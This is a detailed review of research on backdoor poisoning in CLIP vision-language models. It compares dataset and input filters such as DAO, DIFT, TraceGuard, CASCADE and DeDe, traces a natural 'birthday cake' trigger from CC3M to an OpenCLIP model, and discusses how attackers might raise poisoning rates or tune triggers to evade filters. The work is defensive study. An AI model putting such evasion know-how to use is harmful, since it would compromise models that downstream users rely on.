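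Huang and colleagues present the random batch as a way to save computing time, but it also makes the method work. If they compared each image with the whole dataset and kept k at 16, a poisoned image's nearest neighbours would be other poisoned images, and it could look ordinary.

For the patch trigger, they measured how well the scores detect poisoned pairs as the poisoning rate rises. The second column below is calculated from the batch size, and the others give the AUC in percent.

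| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | LID | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.29 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.82 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.01 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 99.66 |
| 10% | 205 | 1.18 | 95.39 | 63.00 | 64.88 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

When 10% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image shares its batch with about 205 other poisoned images. Its 16 nearest neighbours are therefore probably poisoned too, and SLOF does little better than guessing. Raising k, the number of neighbours, to 256 extends the neighbourhood beyond the poisoned images and restores the AUC to 99.99%.

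The rows for 1% and 5% are harder to explain, because a batch at these rates also holds more than sixteen poisoned images, yet the k-dist still separates them perfectly from the clean ones. The poisoned images must therefore be further from each other than clean images are from their neighbours. Two embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so these images are probably much less similar than DECREE requires. This matters because the DECREE experiments included no CLIP encoder that had acquired its backdoor in pretraining. Huang and colleagues do not report the similarities, so confirming this would require measuring them.

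LID is unreliable when used alone as a score. Its AUC falls from 99.29% to almost zero, which means that it still separates poisoned images from clean ones but ranks the clean ones as more suspicious. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate cannot tell which end of the ranking to delete.

### DIFT looks for crowding

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the opposite sign, an abnormally high density. Its experiments used contrastive learning on images without captions, with 1% of the data poisoned. One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. DIFT searches for neighbours in the whole training set instead of a small random batch, so each poisoned image has 499 others it can be close to.

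After each training epoch, DIFT selects the images with the smallest distance to their k-th nearest neighbour. Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so the defender supplies ten clean examples of each class, and DIFT drops candidates that are close to the examples of any class. It intersects the results of successive epochs until the set is stable, then adds images that resemble those already in it.

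DIFT does not start training again from scratch. It fine-tunes the encoder on the n detected images to push their embeddings x apart:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards distance between the images and includes a small constant ε for numerical stability. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the embeddings from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining data.

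With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this cut the ASR of the CTRL attack from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 49.1% to 5.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 50.2% to 45.9%. When Zhu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning step on CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 86.4%. Deleting poison halfway through training does little to remove a backdoor the encoder has already learned, so Huang and colleagues have good reason to start again with a new model.

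DIFT would need changes to work on CLIP's data. Its clean examples depend on a fixed list of classes, which web captions do not provide, and at a poisoning rate of 0.01% the poisoned cluster would be much smaller.

### Detection results on CC3M

Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs because many links had expired. They trained models with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and used "banana" as the main target. Besides the familiar triggers, they tested Nashville, a photo filter that changes the colours of the whole image, and BLTO, a trigger optimised for contrastive learning. They also tested three triggers at once, with either one shared target or three different ones. They ran the patch and targeted poisoning attacks on the ResNet-50 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but most other attacks needed about 0.1%. All figures are percentages,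 and the last three columns of scores are AUCs.

| Attack | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT | DAO, ResNet-50 | DAO, ViT | k-dist, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.86 | 95.27 | 98.48 |
| Label-consistent patch | 95.0 | 19.0 | 97.06 | 70.82 | 69.22 |
| Nashville | 78.7 | 41.4 | 99.62 | 96.83 | 99.06 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 12.2 | 99.85 | 95.59 | 98.45 |
| Blended | 75.9 | 95.8 | 99.88 | 84.50 | 99.68 |
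| SIG | 67.3 | 82.9 | 99.69 | 96.06 | 99.33 |
| BLTO | 98.3 | 13.2 | 99.86 | 94.34 | 91.24 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 28.5 | 99.67 | 96.61 | 95.50 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7 | 36.2 | 98.76 | 86.81 | 78.28 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.96 | 98.16 | 95.71 |

On the ResNet-50, the choice of score hardly matters. SLOF and DAO never differ by more than 0.04 points, and isolation forest, an older method that looks for outliers in the data as a whole, reaches 99.73% on the patch. The poisoned images stand out so clearly that DAO's refinements can add little.

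On the vision transformer, k-dist beats DAO on half of the attacks, and by 15 points on Blended. The poisoned images there must be far from neighbours that are themselves isolated, which makes DAO's ratio less unusual. DAO's theoretical advantage does not guarantee that it filters this kind of data better.

DAO's weakest result, 70.82%, is for the label-consistent attack on the transformer, where the backdoor largely failed, with an ASR of 19.0%. If the model has not learned the patch, it will embed a patched photograph of a banana near other photographs of bananas. But k-dist detected WaNet with an AUC of 98.45% even though the attack's ASR was only 12.2%, perhaps because false captions had moved its images away from similar ones in the embedding space.

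Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 even if the final model will be a different kind. This is sensible given the table, but all the retrained models they report are ResNet-50s. Blended and SIG both had a higher ASR on the transformer, so a few remaining poisoned pairs might do more damage to that model.

An AUC near 100% also doesn't show how many clean pairs a filter removes. To catch 95% of the patched pairs, DAO must flag 0.28% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 2.3 million, that is about 6,400 clean pairs for 219 poisoned ones, so roughly 97% of the flagged pairs are clean. For the label-consistent attack, the same detection rate means flagging 11.45% of the clean pairs, or about 260,000. These lists are suitable for automatic deletion, but a person looking for evidence of an attack would have to go through many clean pairs.

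The results largely hold on CC12M, a similar dataset with about four times as many pairs. With a ResNet-50, DAO's AUC was 99.54% for the patch, 89.66% for the label-consistent attack and above 99% for the other attacks. On RedCaps, a collection of captioned images from Reddit, the AUC for the patch was lower, at 93.75%.

### Why earlier detectors did worse

Two of the methods Huang and colleagues used for comparison come from supervised learning. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the examples with the lowest training loss, since a model quickly learns the shortcut from trigger to label. Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over the first ten epochs, and ABL's AUC for the patch on the ResNet-50 was 27.86%, worse than guessing. In CLIP, the loss on a pair also depends on the other pairs in the batch, which adds noise. That noise alone would bring the AUC towards 50%, so the patched pairs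 must also have had higher average losses than most clean ones.

Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that leaves the model's output unchanged, and scores the image by that part's size. In supervised learning, poisoned images have small scores because the trigger alone determines the output. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in CLIP and changed the rule to flag large scores. This gave an AUC of 97.17% for the patch on the ResNet-50 but 8.40% on the transformer, where the original rule would have scored 91.60%. As with LID, a defender without labelled poisoned examples would not know which rule to apply.

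SafeCLIP combines detection with robust training. A short warm-up trains the model mostly on images and captions separately, so it has little chance to learn false pairings. SafeCLIP then divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set by how well image and caption match, and trains on image-caption pairings only in the safe set. As a detector on the ResNet-50, it had an AUC of 83.42% for the patch attack and 46.93% for the label-consistent attack, whose captions match their images. AUC is a somewhat unfair measure of SafeCLIP, which aims to produce a clean model rather than a complete list of poisoned pairs, so the ASR after training is a better basis for comparison.

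### Removing a tenth of the dataset

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. For the patch, the ASR fell from 100% to 0%, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet went from 17.0% to 16.2%. The table compares the ASR after filtering, in percent, with the ASR under RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which train on the unfiltered data. The last column shows filtering with an added training objective that compares images with images and captions with captions, because RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both include one.

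| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter and retrain | With added objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent patch | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nashville | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blended | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
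| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Filtering worked especially well against targeted poisoning, which neither of the other methods weakened at all. The added objective removed nearly all that remained of the Nashville and three-target backdoors. SafeCLIP uses similar objectives without first removing the outliers and left an ASR of 54.5% for Nashville, so both filtering and the added objective seem necessary.

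The number of poisoned pairs left after filtering is a poor predictor of the remaining ASR. DAO can catch 95% of the Nashville pairs while flagging only 0.27% of clean ones, so removing 10% of the data must have left at most 115 of about 2,300 poisoned pairs. The ASR was still 9.6%. In the label-consistent attack, removing 10% left at least 80 of about 1,600 poisoned pairs, and the ASR was zero. Some triggers evidently need fewer examples than others, and we can't tell which from a detection score.

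Filtering lowered zero-shot accuracy by only about 0.3 points on average across nine attacks, partly because CC3M contains a lot of useless material. When Huang and colleagues ran the detector on the dataset without adding any poison, it flagged placeholder pictures that had replaced expired images and didn't match the captions. It also flagged a group of birthday-cake images that proved to be a natural backdoor.

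However, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet may miss some of the damage from filtering. A picture can be isolated because its subject is rare, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover few rare subjects. The linear probe results may reflect this damage. In the test with three triggers and one target, average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2% after filtering, and accuracy on photographs of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. The losses were much smaller for the other attacks, so this drop could be due to chance in one training run, but it does not fit the claim that removing 10% of the data leaves performance unaffected.

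A defender also doesn't know how much data to remove. In later tests, removing 1% was enough for the patch and 5% to 10% for the other triggers. The researchers found these amounts by measuring the ASR, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

Scoring CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude training the scoring model, which takes about 100 GPU hours. Training the final model takes roughly another 100, so the whole procedure needs some 200 GPU hours, including one for scoring. On CC12M, a single training run takes 400 GPU hours. A defender who would have trained one model anyway uses about twice as much compute, but can reuse the cleaned dataset for any number of models.

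### Is filtering equivalent to robust training?

Huang and colleagues support their approach with a theoretical result, which they summarise as showing that removing poisoned data is equivalent to robust training under mild assumptions. It comes from Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, who studied classifiers with two classes. Their measure of robustness is the loss under the worst patch that an attacker could apply:

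$$\mathcal{L}(h,S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\sup_{\text{patch}}\mathbf{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y\}\right]$$

For each example x with label y, the term in brackets is 1 if any allowed patch makes the classifier h give the wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average of this term over the dataset S.

They prove that if an algorithm can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean data, then minimising this loss on what remains gives a classifier that resists every allowed patch on new data. They also prove the converse, that anyone who can train such a classifier despite the poison can use it to filter the dataset. Intuitively, a robust classifier ignores the patch, so it exposes the false labels by disagreeing with them.

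The theorems hold under several conditions:

- The defender knows the set of patches that the attacker may use, and none of them changes an example's true label.
- Some classifier in the family under consideration labels all clean data correctly.
- The robust loss has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the classifiers are, and there is enough clean data relative to it.
- Poison makes up at most a third of the data for the first theorem and a sixth for the second.
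- Training on the filtered data minimises the robust loss, which amounts to adversarial training.

Of the theorems' assumptions, only the limit on the share of poison is easy to meet with CC3M. CLIP is not a two-class classifier, the defender does not know the patches, and Huang and colleagues retrain with CLIP's ordinary loss. Filtering is still a reasonable goal, because the theorems show that it is no harder in principle than robust training. But they do not imply that any particular filter, followed by ordinary training, produces a safe CLIP model, and the evidence for that is the measured ASR.

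Another result in the same paper fits the experiments on CLIP better. Manoj and Blum show that in some settings a backdoor succeeds once the dataset contains enough poisoned examples, however small their share. A filter that removes a fixed percentage of the poisoned pairs could therefore fail on a larger dataset, because more of them would remain.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Outlier detection requires the full training set and control over training. It also relies on poison being rare within each batch and on the scoring model having learned something unusual about the poisoned images. An attacker could try to violate either of the last two conditions.

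The simplest way to evade detection is to raise the poisoning rate, but defeating SLOF with k = 16 takes a rate of about 10%, and a larger k restores detection. Huang and colleagues reasonably consider such rates too expensive for web-scale data, but they are more plausible in a small dataset collected for fine-tuning.

An attacker who makes poisoned images look less isolated is harder to rule out. Huang and colleagues tested one who controls the training run and adds the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the loss, so that training pushes the score down. The AUC of SLOF instead rose from 99.86% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 17.00% to 15.94%. They attribute this to the attacker being able to lower the score only relative to the images in one batch, while the defender draws different ones.

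The test gives the attacker a power that would be useless here, because defenders train the scoring model themselves. A real attacker can change only the data, for instance by choosing triggers and source images that end up close to clean ones, which Huang and colleagues did not test. One failed attempt with one trigger is also weak evidence that every attempt would fail.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, argue that density is the wrong thing to measure for this reason. An attack works because many examples push the model towards the same target, and poisoned pairs can do that while having the same density as clean ones. TraceGuard looks for traces of the shared push. One of its six measures takes an image's k nearest neighbours and asks whether their captions resemble the image's own:

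$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}_k(i)}\cos\big(T_i,T_j\big)$$

T_i and T_j are the caption embeddings, and the neighbours are found from the image embeddings. A patched picture of a dog with a caption about a banana has other dogs as neighbours, and their captions do not mention bananas, so the score is low. A second measure deletes short phrases from the caption and records how much the score improves, and deleting "banana" should improve it a lot. A third counts how often the same phrase recurs in the dataset.

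The embeddings come from public encoders, so the defender does not have to train a model on the poisoned data. TraceGuard also sets how much to remove from each dataset. Over 19 attack configurations, which include models that generate text as well as CLIP-style ones, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of them, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training. Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard can still fail against attackers who adapt to it, and that it removes data unnecessarily when none is poisoned.

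### A second test of DAO

CASCADE, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, also relies on pretrained encoders. A captioning network predicts what an image's caption should look like, and CASCADE takes the 100 pairs whose real captions deviate most as a sample of the poison. It then measures how far every doubtful caption t is from this sample R:

$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t'\in R}\cos(t,t')$$

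With an error limit of 5%, CASCADE accepts a pair as clean only if at most four of the 100 sample captions are as far from the rest of the sample as this caption is. If the sample were drawn at random from the poisoned pairs, this rule would accept at most 5% of the doubtful poisoned pairs. But the sample consists of the worst-matched pairs, so the guarantee is only approximate, as the researchers acknowledge. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many clean pairs CASCADE removes.

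Chen and colleagues compared CASCADE with DAO on CC3M at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Over nine attacks, the average AUC was 92.94% for DAO and 98.67% for CASCADE. After filtering, the average ASR was 3.71% with DAO and 0.12% with CASCADE. DAO had its lowest AUC, 82.74%, on the label-consistent attack, and BadCLIP still had an ASR of 11.62% after DAO filtering. Chen and colleagues started from pretrained encoders and used a very low learning rate, while Huang and colleagues trained from scratch, so their figures are not directly comparable.

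The figures themselves also have problems. For Blended, Chen and colleagues report that DAO catches every poisoned pair while flagging 3.33% of the clean ones. That implies an AUC of at least 96.67%, but they give 84.50%. Their figures for BadNets conflict in the same way. Seven of the eight false-positive rates they give for ABL and SafeCLIP on BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG match those Huang and colleagues had already published, to the second decimal. Huang and colleagues' figures were for catching 95% of the poison, with less of the data poisoned, whereas Chen and colleagues present theirs as the rates for catching all of it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that CASCADE is better, and DAO still lacks a reliable independent test on CLIP.

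## The birthday-cake images: one backdoor traced from a dataset to a released model

Outlier detection can also find suspicious pairs in a dataset with no known attack. Huang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on CC3M without adding any poison and ranked the images by their outlier scores. The high-scoring images included a group of near-identical pictures that shared the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They appear 798 times (about 0.03% of the dataset), which is more than the 300 pairs Carlini and Terzis needed to plant a working backdoor.

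Huang and colleagues then searched for a trigger that makes a model match any image to this caption. They found one in their own model and another in a ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and releases CLIP models. If they are right about the cause, people have been downloading a model with a backdoor that nobody planted.

### From odd pictures to a target caption

The small random batch also explains why an outlier detector flagged pictures that have hundreds of near-copies. If 798 of 2.3 million pairs show the cake, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.7 of them on average, and a cake picture is the only one in its batch about half the time. Nearly all of its sixteen nearest neighbours are therefore pictures of something else. The model must also have placed the cake pictures well away from other images, or they would not have stood out.

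The detector also flagged the placeholder pictures for expired images, so a high score alone was not enough to suggest a backdoor. The placeholders look alike, as the cake pictures do, but each has the caption of the picture it replaced, so they don't teach the model to link one image with one text. The cake pictures do teach that link, as an attacker's poisoned pairs would. Someone had to look at the flagged images to notice this difference.

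An ordinary cleaning step in the construction of CC3M may have produced the shared caption, though this is a guess. *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes how Google automatically replaced specific details with general terms, so that "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert". The cake caption reads as if a number has dropped out of it. A series of stock pictures with candles for different ages could have started with different captions and ended up with the same one.

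### Searching with a known target

DECREE looks for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different images similar to each other, because the defender does not know which embedding an attacker has chosen as the target. Huang and colleagues had a candidate target, the embedding of the cake caption. Their search adds a pattern to clean images and adjusts it to bring their embeddings closer to the caption's embedding.

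(The formula in their paper minimises the similarity between the two embeddings, which would move the images away from the caption. The term must therefore stand for a distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity.)

The method resembles Neural Cleanse, with a caption in place of a class label. It needs CLIP's text encoder as well as the image encoder, and each search tests only one caption. A classifier has a fixed list of labels to try, but there is no such list of captions, and few people would think to try this one. A scanner that went through ImageNet's 1,000 classes would not test it, because it is not one of them. The idea of testing this caption came from the training data and would have been very hard to reach from the model alone.

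The two searches also have different success criteria. A pattern could make the cake caption the closest caption for nearly every image and still leave the image embeddings too far apart to meet DECREE's.

To measure the ASR, Huang and colleagues added the cake caption to the ImageNet classes as an extra option and put the recovered pattern on every image in the validation set. The ASR was 92.38% for their own model and 98.92% for OpenCLIP's. (Their project page gives 98.8% for the OpenCLIP model.)

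These figures apply to a classifier that has the cake caption among its options. Most applications would not include that caption, and the pattern's effect on them is unknown. The pattern might push images towards the nearest available class, perhaps another food, or just make the predictions less reliable.

### A control with a different starting point

A high ASR does not prove that the model learned a backdoor from the repeated pictures, because optimisation can also find patterns that mislead models with no known backdoor, as AdvCLIP's universal perturbations do. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of search with another caption as the target, and it reached ASRs of only 45.37% and 13.09% on the two models.

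Part of this large gap could come from the searches' different starting points. The search for the cake trigger began with one of the cake images, which already matches the cake caption, so it started close to a solution. The control searches began with random patterns and may have stopped at poor results because the optimisation got stuck.

A matched control would start from a picture that fits the control caption, such as a photograph of a red bicycle for a caption describing one. It would use the same number of steps and the same limit on the pattern's size as the cake search. Running the cake search from random noise as well would show how much the starting image helps. An even better test would use many captions, some that occur once in CC3M and others that occur dozens or hundreds of times. If repetition causes the backdoor, the ASR should tend to rise with the number of copies.

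Even the control results are far above chance. Random guessing among about a thousand captions would pick the target 0.1% of the time, so an ASR of 13.09% is roughly 130 times chance. The search evidently creates some response to almost any caption, so the evidence for a cake backdoor is how much higher the ASR was for the cake caption than for the controls.

The size of the pattern matters too. If a cake picture covers most of an image, a model that labels the image as a cake is correct. The result is only worrying if people would still recognise the original image. The ASR does not measure this, so a fair comparison would report how much of each image the cake and control patterns cover.

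The most direct test of the cause would be to delete the 798 pairs, retrain the model and repeat the search. If the ASR stayed high, the repeated pictures could not be the main cause. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on filtered data would have been convenient for this search, because most of the cake pictures had probably been removed from that data.

### From CC3M to a model trained on CC12M

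The link to the OpenCLIP model has another gap, because Huang and colleagues found the pictures in CC3M, but OpenCLIP trained this ResNet-50 on CC12M. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) explains that this dataset of 12 million pairs was built by relaxing the rules for collecting CC3M. The same web pages could easily have supplied pictures to both datasets, but the similar collection method does not establish that the cake series is in both.

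Huang and colleagues state in their poster that the backdoors in CC3M have been injected into the OpenCLIP model, which is more than this evidence supports. They make the same claim in the summary of the notes accompanying their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*. Later in those notes, however, they write only that they *suspect* the cake images are natural backdoor samples that models trained on Conceptual Captions have learned.

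Someone could check the connection by counting the cake pictures in CC12M. The captions may not be identical, particularly if CC12M kept details that CC3M removed, but similar captions should still teach the model a similar association. Someone could also add the recovered pattern to images and test them on a ResNet-50 CLIP trained on unrelated data. If that model also matched the images to the cake caption, the pattern would be relying on something CLIP models have in common, as DECREE's "television" pattern did.

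I think the high ASR on the OpenCLIP model is good evidence that the model responds unusually strongly to this kind of cake picture, but weaker evidence that the 798 pictures in CC3M, or copies of them in CC12M, are the reason.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The cake case is unusual because it has a suspected cause in the data, but triggers seem to be common in models that nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, with at least one in every model. Six of the ten researchers also worked on DECREE.

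Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by what the model does, whether or not anyone planted it. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and some fixed transformation must make it assign most inputs of at least one class to a chosen target. People must still see the transformed input as belonging to its original class. To search for such a transformation g, with adjustable parameters θ, they minimise

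$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\big(f(g_\theta(x)),y_t\big)+\lambda k\left(\frac{d(g_\theta(x),x)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

The first term measures how far the classifier f is from giving the transformed image the target label y_t. The second term is a penalty on the size of the change, d, where β is the largest change allowed. The constants λ and k set the weight of this penalty, and an exponent b above 1 makes it rise steeply as the change grows. The researchers use the limit on size in place of human judgement because they cannot ask a person about every candidate.

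One ImageNet classifier had a natural trigger of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that made it assign 93.82% of the validation images to the target class. The planted trigger used for comparison, in another model, was about five times as large. Natural triggers also exist in language models. Adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review reversed one model's judgement of whether the review was positive in 90% of test cases.

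Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset, and partly to the model's architecture and training procedure. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation of the cake trigger. However, none of the models that Tao and colleagues describe in detail is a CLIP model, so it is still unknown how many natural backdoors CLIP models have.

A natural backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a weakness to adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors with universal adversarial perturbations, as originally defined. Such a perturbation changes every pixel by a small amount and needs no particular target class. A natural backdoor's trigger leads to a chosen target class and can be a visible patch or a change of style. These are differences of degree in what the search for them allows, and neither requires an attacker to have tampered with the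 training data.

Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both in the same way. Anyone who downloads a public model can run the search, find a trigger and put it on images they send to systems built on that model. The researchers report that retraining a model on the triggers they find removes natural backdoors and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points.

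### What "clean" means in a detector's test

Measuring a backdoor detector's false alarms requires clean models. Feng and colleagues treated 111 encoders as clean because nobody had planted a backdoor in them, and they expected clean encoders to have no dense area that a small trigger could reach. But natural backdoors in ordinary classifiers show that a model can have triggers even if nobody planted a backdoor in it.

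The OpenCLIP model would be hard to label in such a test. Suppose it were one of twelve CLIP encoders labelled clean, and DECREE flagged it but none of the others. Judged by its history, the model would be a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate would be 8.3%. If the researchers relabelled it as backdoored, the same scan would give DECREE one more correct detection and a false-alarm rate of zero among the remaining eleven.

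The right label depends on the purpose of the scan. An investigator who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model should count the cake trigger as a false alarm. A developer deciding whether to use the model has good reason to care about any small trigger that works, whatever its origin.

The 24 clean CLIP encoders that Feng and colleagues tested all came from OpenAI's ResNet-50, and nobody outside OpenAI can search its training data for repeated pictures. None of these encoders scored below DECREE's threshold, which suggests that no small pattern makes all their embeddings alike, or at least that DECREE's search found none. This does not rule out a pattern that moves most images towards one particular caption. The two encoders that DECREE wrongly flagged were trained on CIFAR-10. They could have had natural backdoors, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

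Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in every model they examined, so solving this by admitting only models without one might leave no negative examples. It would be more workable to record whether anyone tampered with a model and, separately, the smallest trigger that reaches a given ASR. The target captions for the second measurement would sensibly include some that are heavily repeated in the training data.

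There seems to be no published DECREE score for OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 or for the model that Huang and colleagues trained. Scoring the OpenCLIP model would be a useful start. A low score would mean that DECREE can detect a backdoor that nobody planted, provided that comparable encoders trained without the cake pictures score higher. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the cake trigger might be too large to count as a backdoor, or it might work without making the embeddings similar enough for DECREE to detect.

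## DeDe and CLIPGuard: checking images sent to a suspect model

Researchers use "sample detection" for two tasks. Some methods, such as local outlier detection, score training pairs. Others examine the images that people send to a finished model and reject those that seem to carry a trigger. This second task needs no access to the training set, so someone who only downloaded the model can do it. *CLIP-Inspector* calls the two tasks dataset-level and input-level detection, but paper titles often don't distinguish between them.

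Missed images have different consequences when filtering training data and when checking images sent to a deployed model. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used its detector to filter a training set in which 1% of the images carried BadCLIP's trigger. The detector found 73.4% of them, but a model trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 73.1%, compared with 88.9% without filtering. Blocking the same share of triggered images at a deployed model would have stopped nearly three quarters of the attempts.

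An early input-level detector for CLIP needs only image and text embeddings. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, compare such a check to a firewall, for defenders who cannot protect or correct the model itself. They have a language model write several accurate descriptions of each class, and one text that names the class and then adds an unrelated sentence. The score of an image x is

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{y}\Big[\cos\big(E_I(x),D_y\big)-\cos\big(E_I(x),R_y\big)\Big]$$

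where E_I is the image encoder, D_y is the average embedding of the descriptions of class y, and R_y is the embedding of the text with the unrelated sentence. A clean image matches the two kinds of text differently. A triggered image reacts less to the change because its embedding contains little about what the picture shows, so a low score is suspicious.

On ResNet-50 models with BadNets and Blended triggers, the average AUC was between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on the target class. Checking 50,000 images took just over three minutes, or about 4 milliseconds each. The AUC was only 0.694 against BadCLIP, but it rose to 0.909 after a CleanCLIP repair, even though the backdoor still worked 90.2% of the time.

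### DeDe: rebuilding an image from its embedding

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) detects triggered images without using text. It trains a decoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images from the suspect encoder's embeddings. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder may produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or a meaningless image. The difference between the input and its reconstruction determines the image's score.

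An embedding keeps too little detail to rebuild an image from it alone, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original:

$$\hat x=h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M_\alpha\odot x)\big),\qquad \ell(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$$

Here f is the suspect encoder, and M_α is a mask that hides a share α of the image. A second network h_e encodes the visible patches, and the decoder h_d produces the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts h_e and h_d to lower the squared error ℓ while f stays fixed. The procedure needs only the embeddings from f, so in principle it could work with an online service whose weights are not public.

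The mask usually hides 90% of the image during training and 99% during testing, which forces the decoder to rely more on the embedding. DeDe flags an image if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average training error. Clean images are also harder to rebuild when less of them is visible, so this threshold may cause false alarms.

The decoder's training images need no labels. They can come from the encoder's own training data, with less than 1% poisoned, or from an unrelated public dataset. Training on 50,000 small images took about 71 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics processor.

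Hou and colleagues tested three attacks, including DRUPE, on ResNet-18 encoders trained without captions, and two on CLIP vision transformers. DRUPE makes the embeddings of triggered images blend in with those of clean images. Half of the 10,000 test images carried a trigger. ASSET, a competing detector, needs some verified clean images from the original training data.

| Attack | DeDe: triggered images caught | DeDe: false alarms | DeDe AUC | DeDe AUC, unrelated training data | ASSET AUC | Adapted DECREE AUC |
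|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.362 |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.799 | – |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.858 | 0.344 |
| Carlini and Terzis (CLIP) | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.348 |
| BadCLIP (CLIP) | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.773 | – |

In every row, DeDe's detection rate and false-alarm rate add up to almost exactly 100%. That happens at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of triggered images as it wrongly flags of clean ones. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images are triggered, so a defender who uses the 1.5 rule may get quite different rates.

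BadCLIP was the hardest case for DeDe, especially with unrelated training data. The AUC in that setting was 0.798, but it was 0.936 when only 1% of the test images were triggered. DeDe scores each image separately, so the share of triggered images should not matter much. The gap suggests that results vary between runs.

It is also unclear how strong this BadCLIP backdoor was. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on the encoder had an ASR of 98.3% when the classifier's training data was also poisoned, but only 11.7% when that data was clean. With an unattacked encoder, the ASR was 10.2%.

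The CTRL result depended on special settings. Hou and colleagues hid only 75% of each image in training and added noise images to fill empty regions of the embedding space. A defender who does not know the attack would have no reason to make these changes.

### Turning DECREE into an image detector

DECREE gives one verdict per encoder and no score for individual images. To compare it with DeDe, Hou and colleagues measured the L2 distance between the trigger DECREE recovered and the same region of each test image. This distance should be small for images that contain the trigger.

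The resulting AUCs of about 0.35 are worse than guessing, even though DECREE had correctly identified the encoders backdoored with BadEncoder and with Carlini and Terzis's attack. Recovered triggers often look unlike the attacker's own, so they can be useless as templates even when they are good evidence of a backdoor. The comparison is a reasonable test of this adaptation, but not of DECREE's ability to judge encoders.

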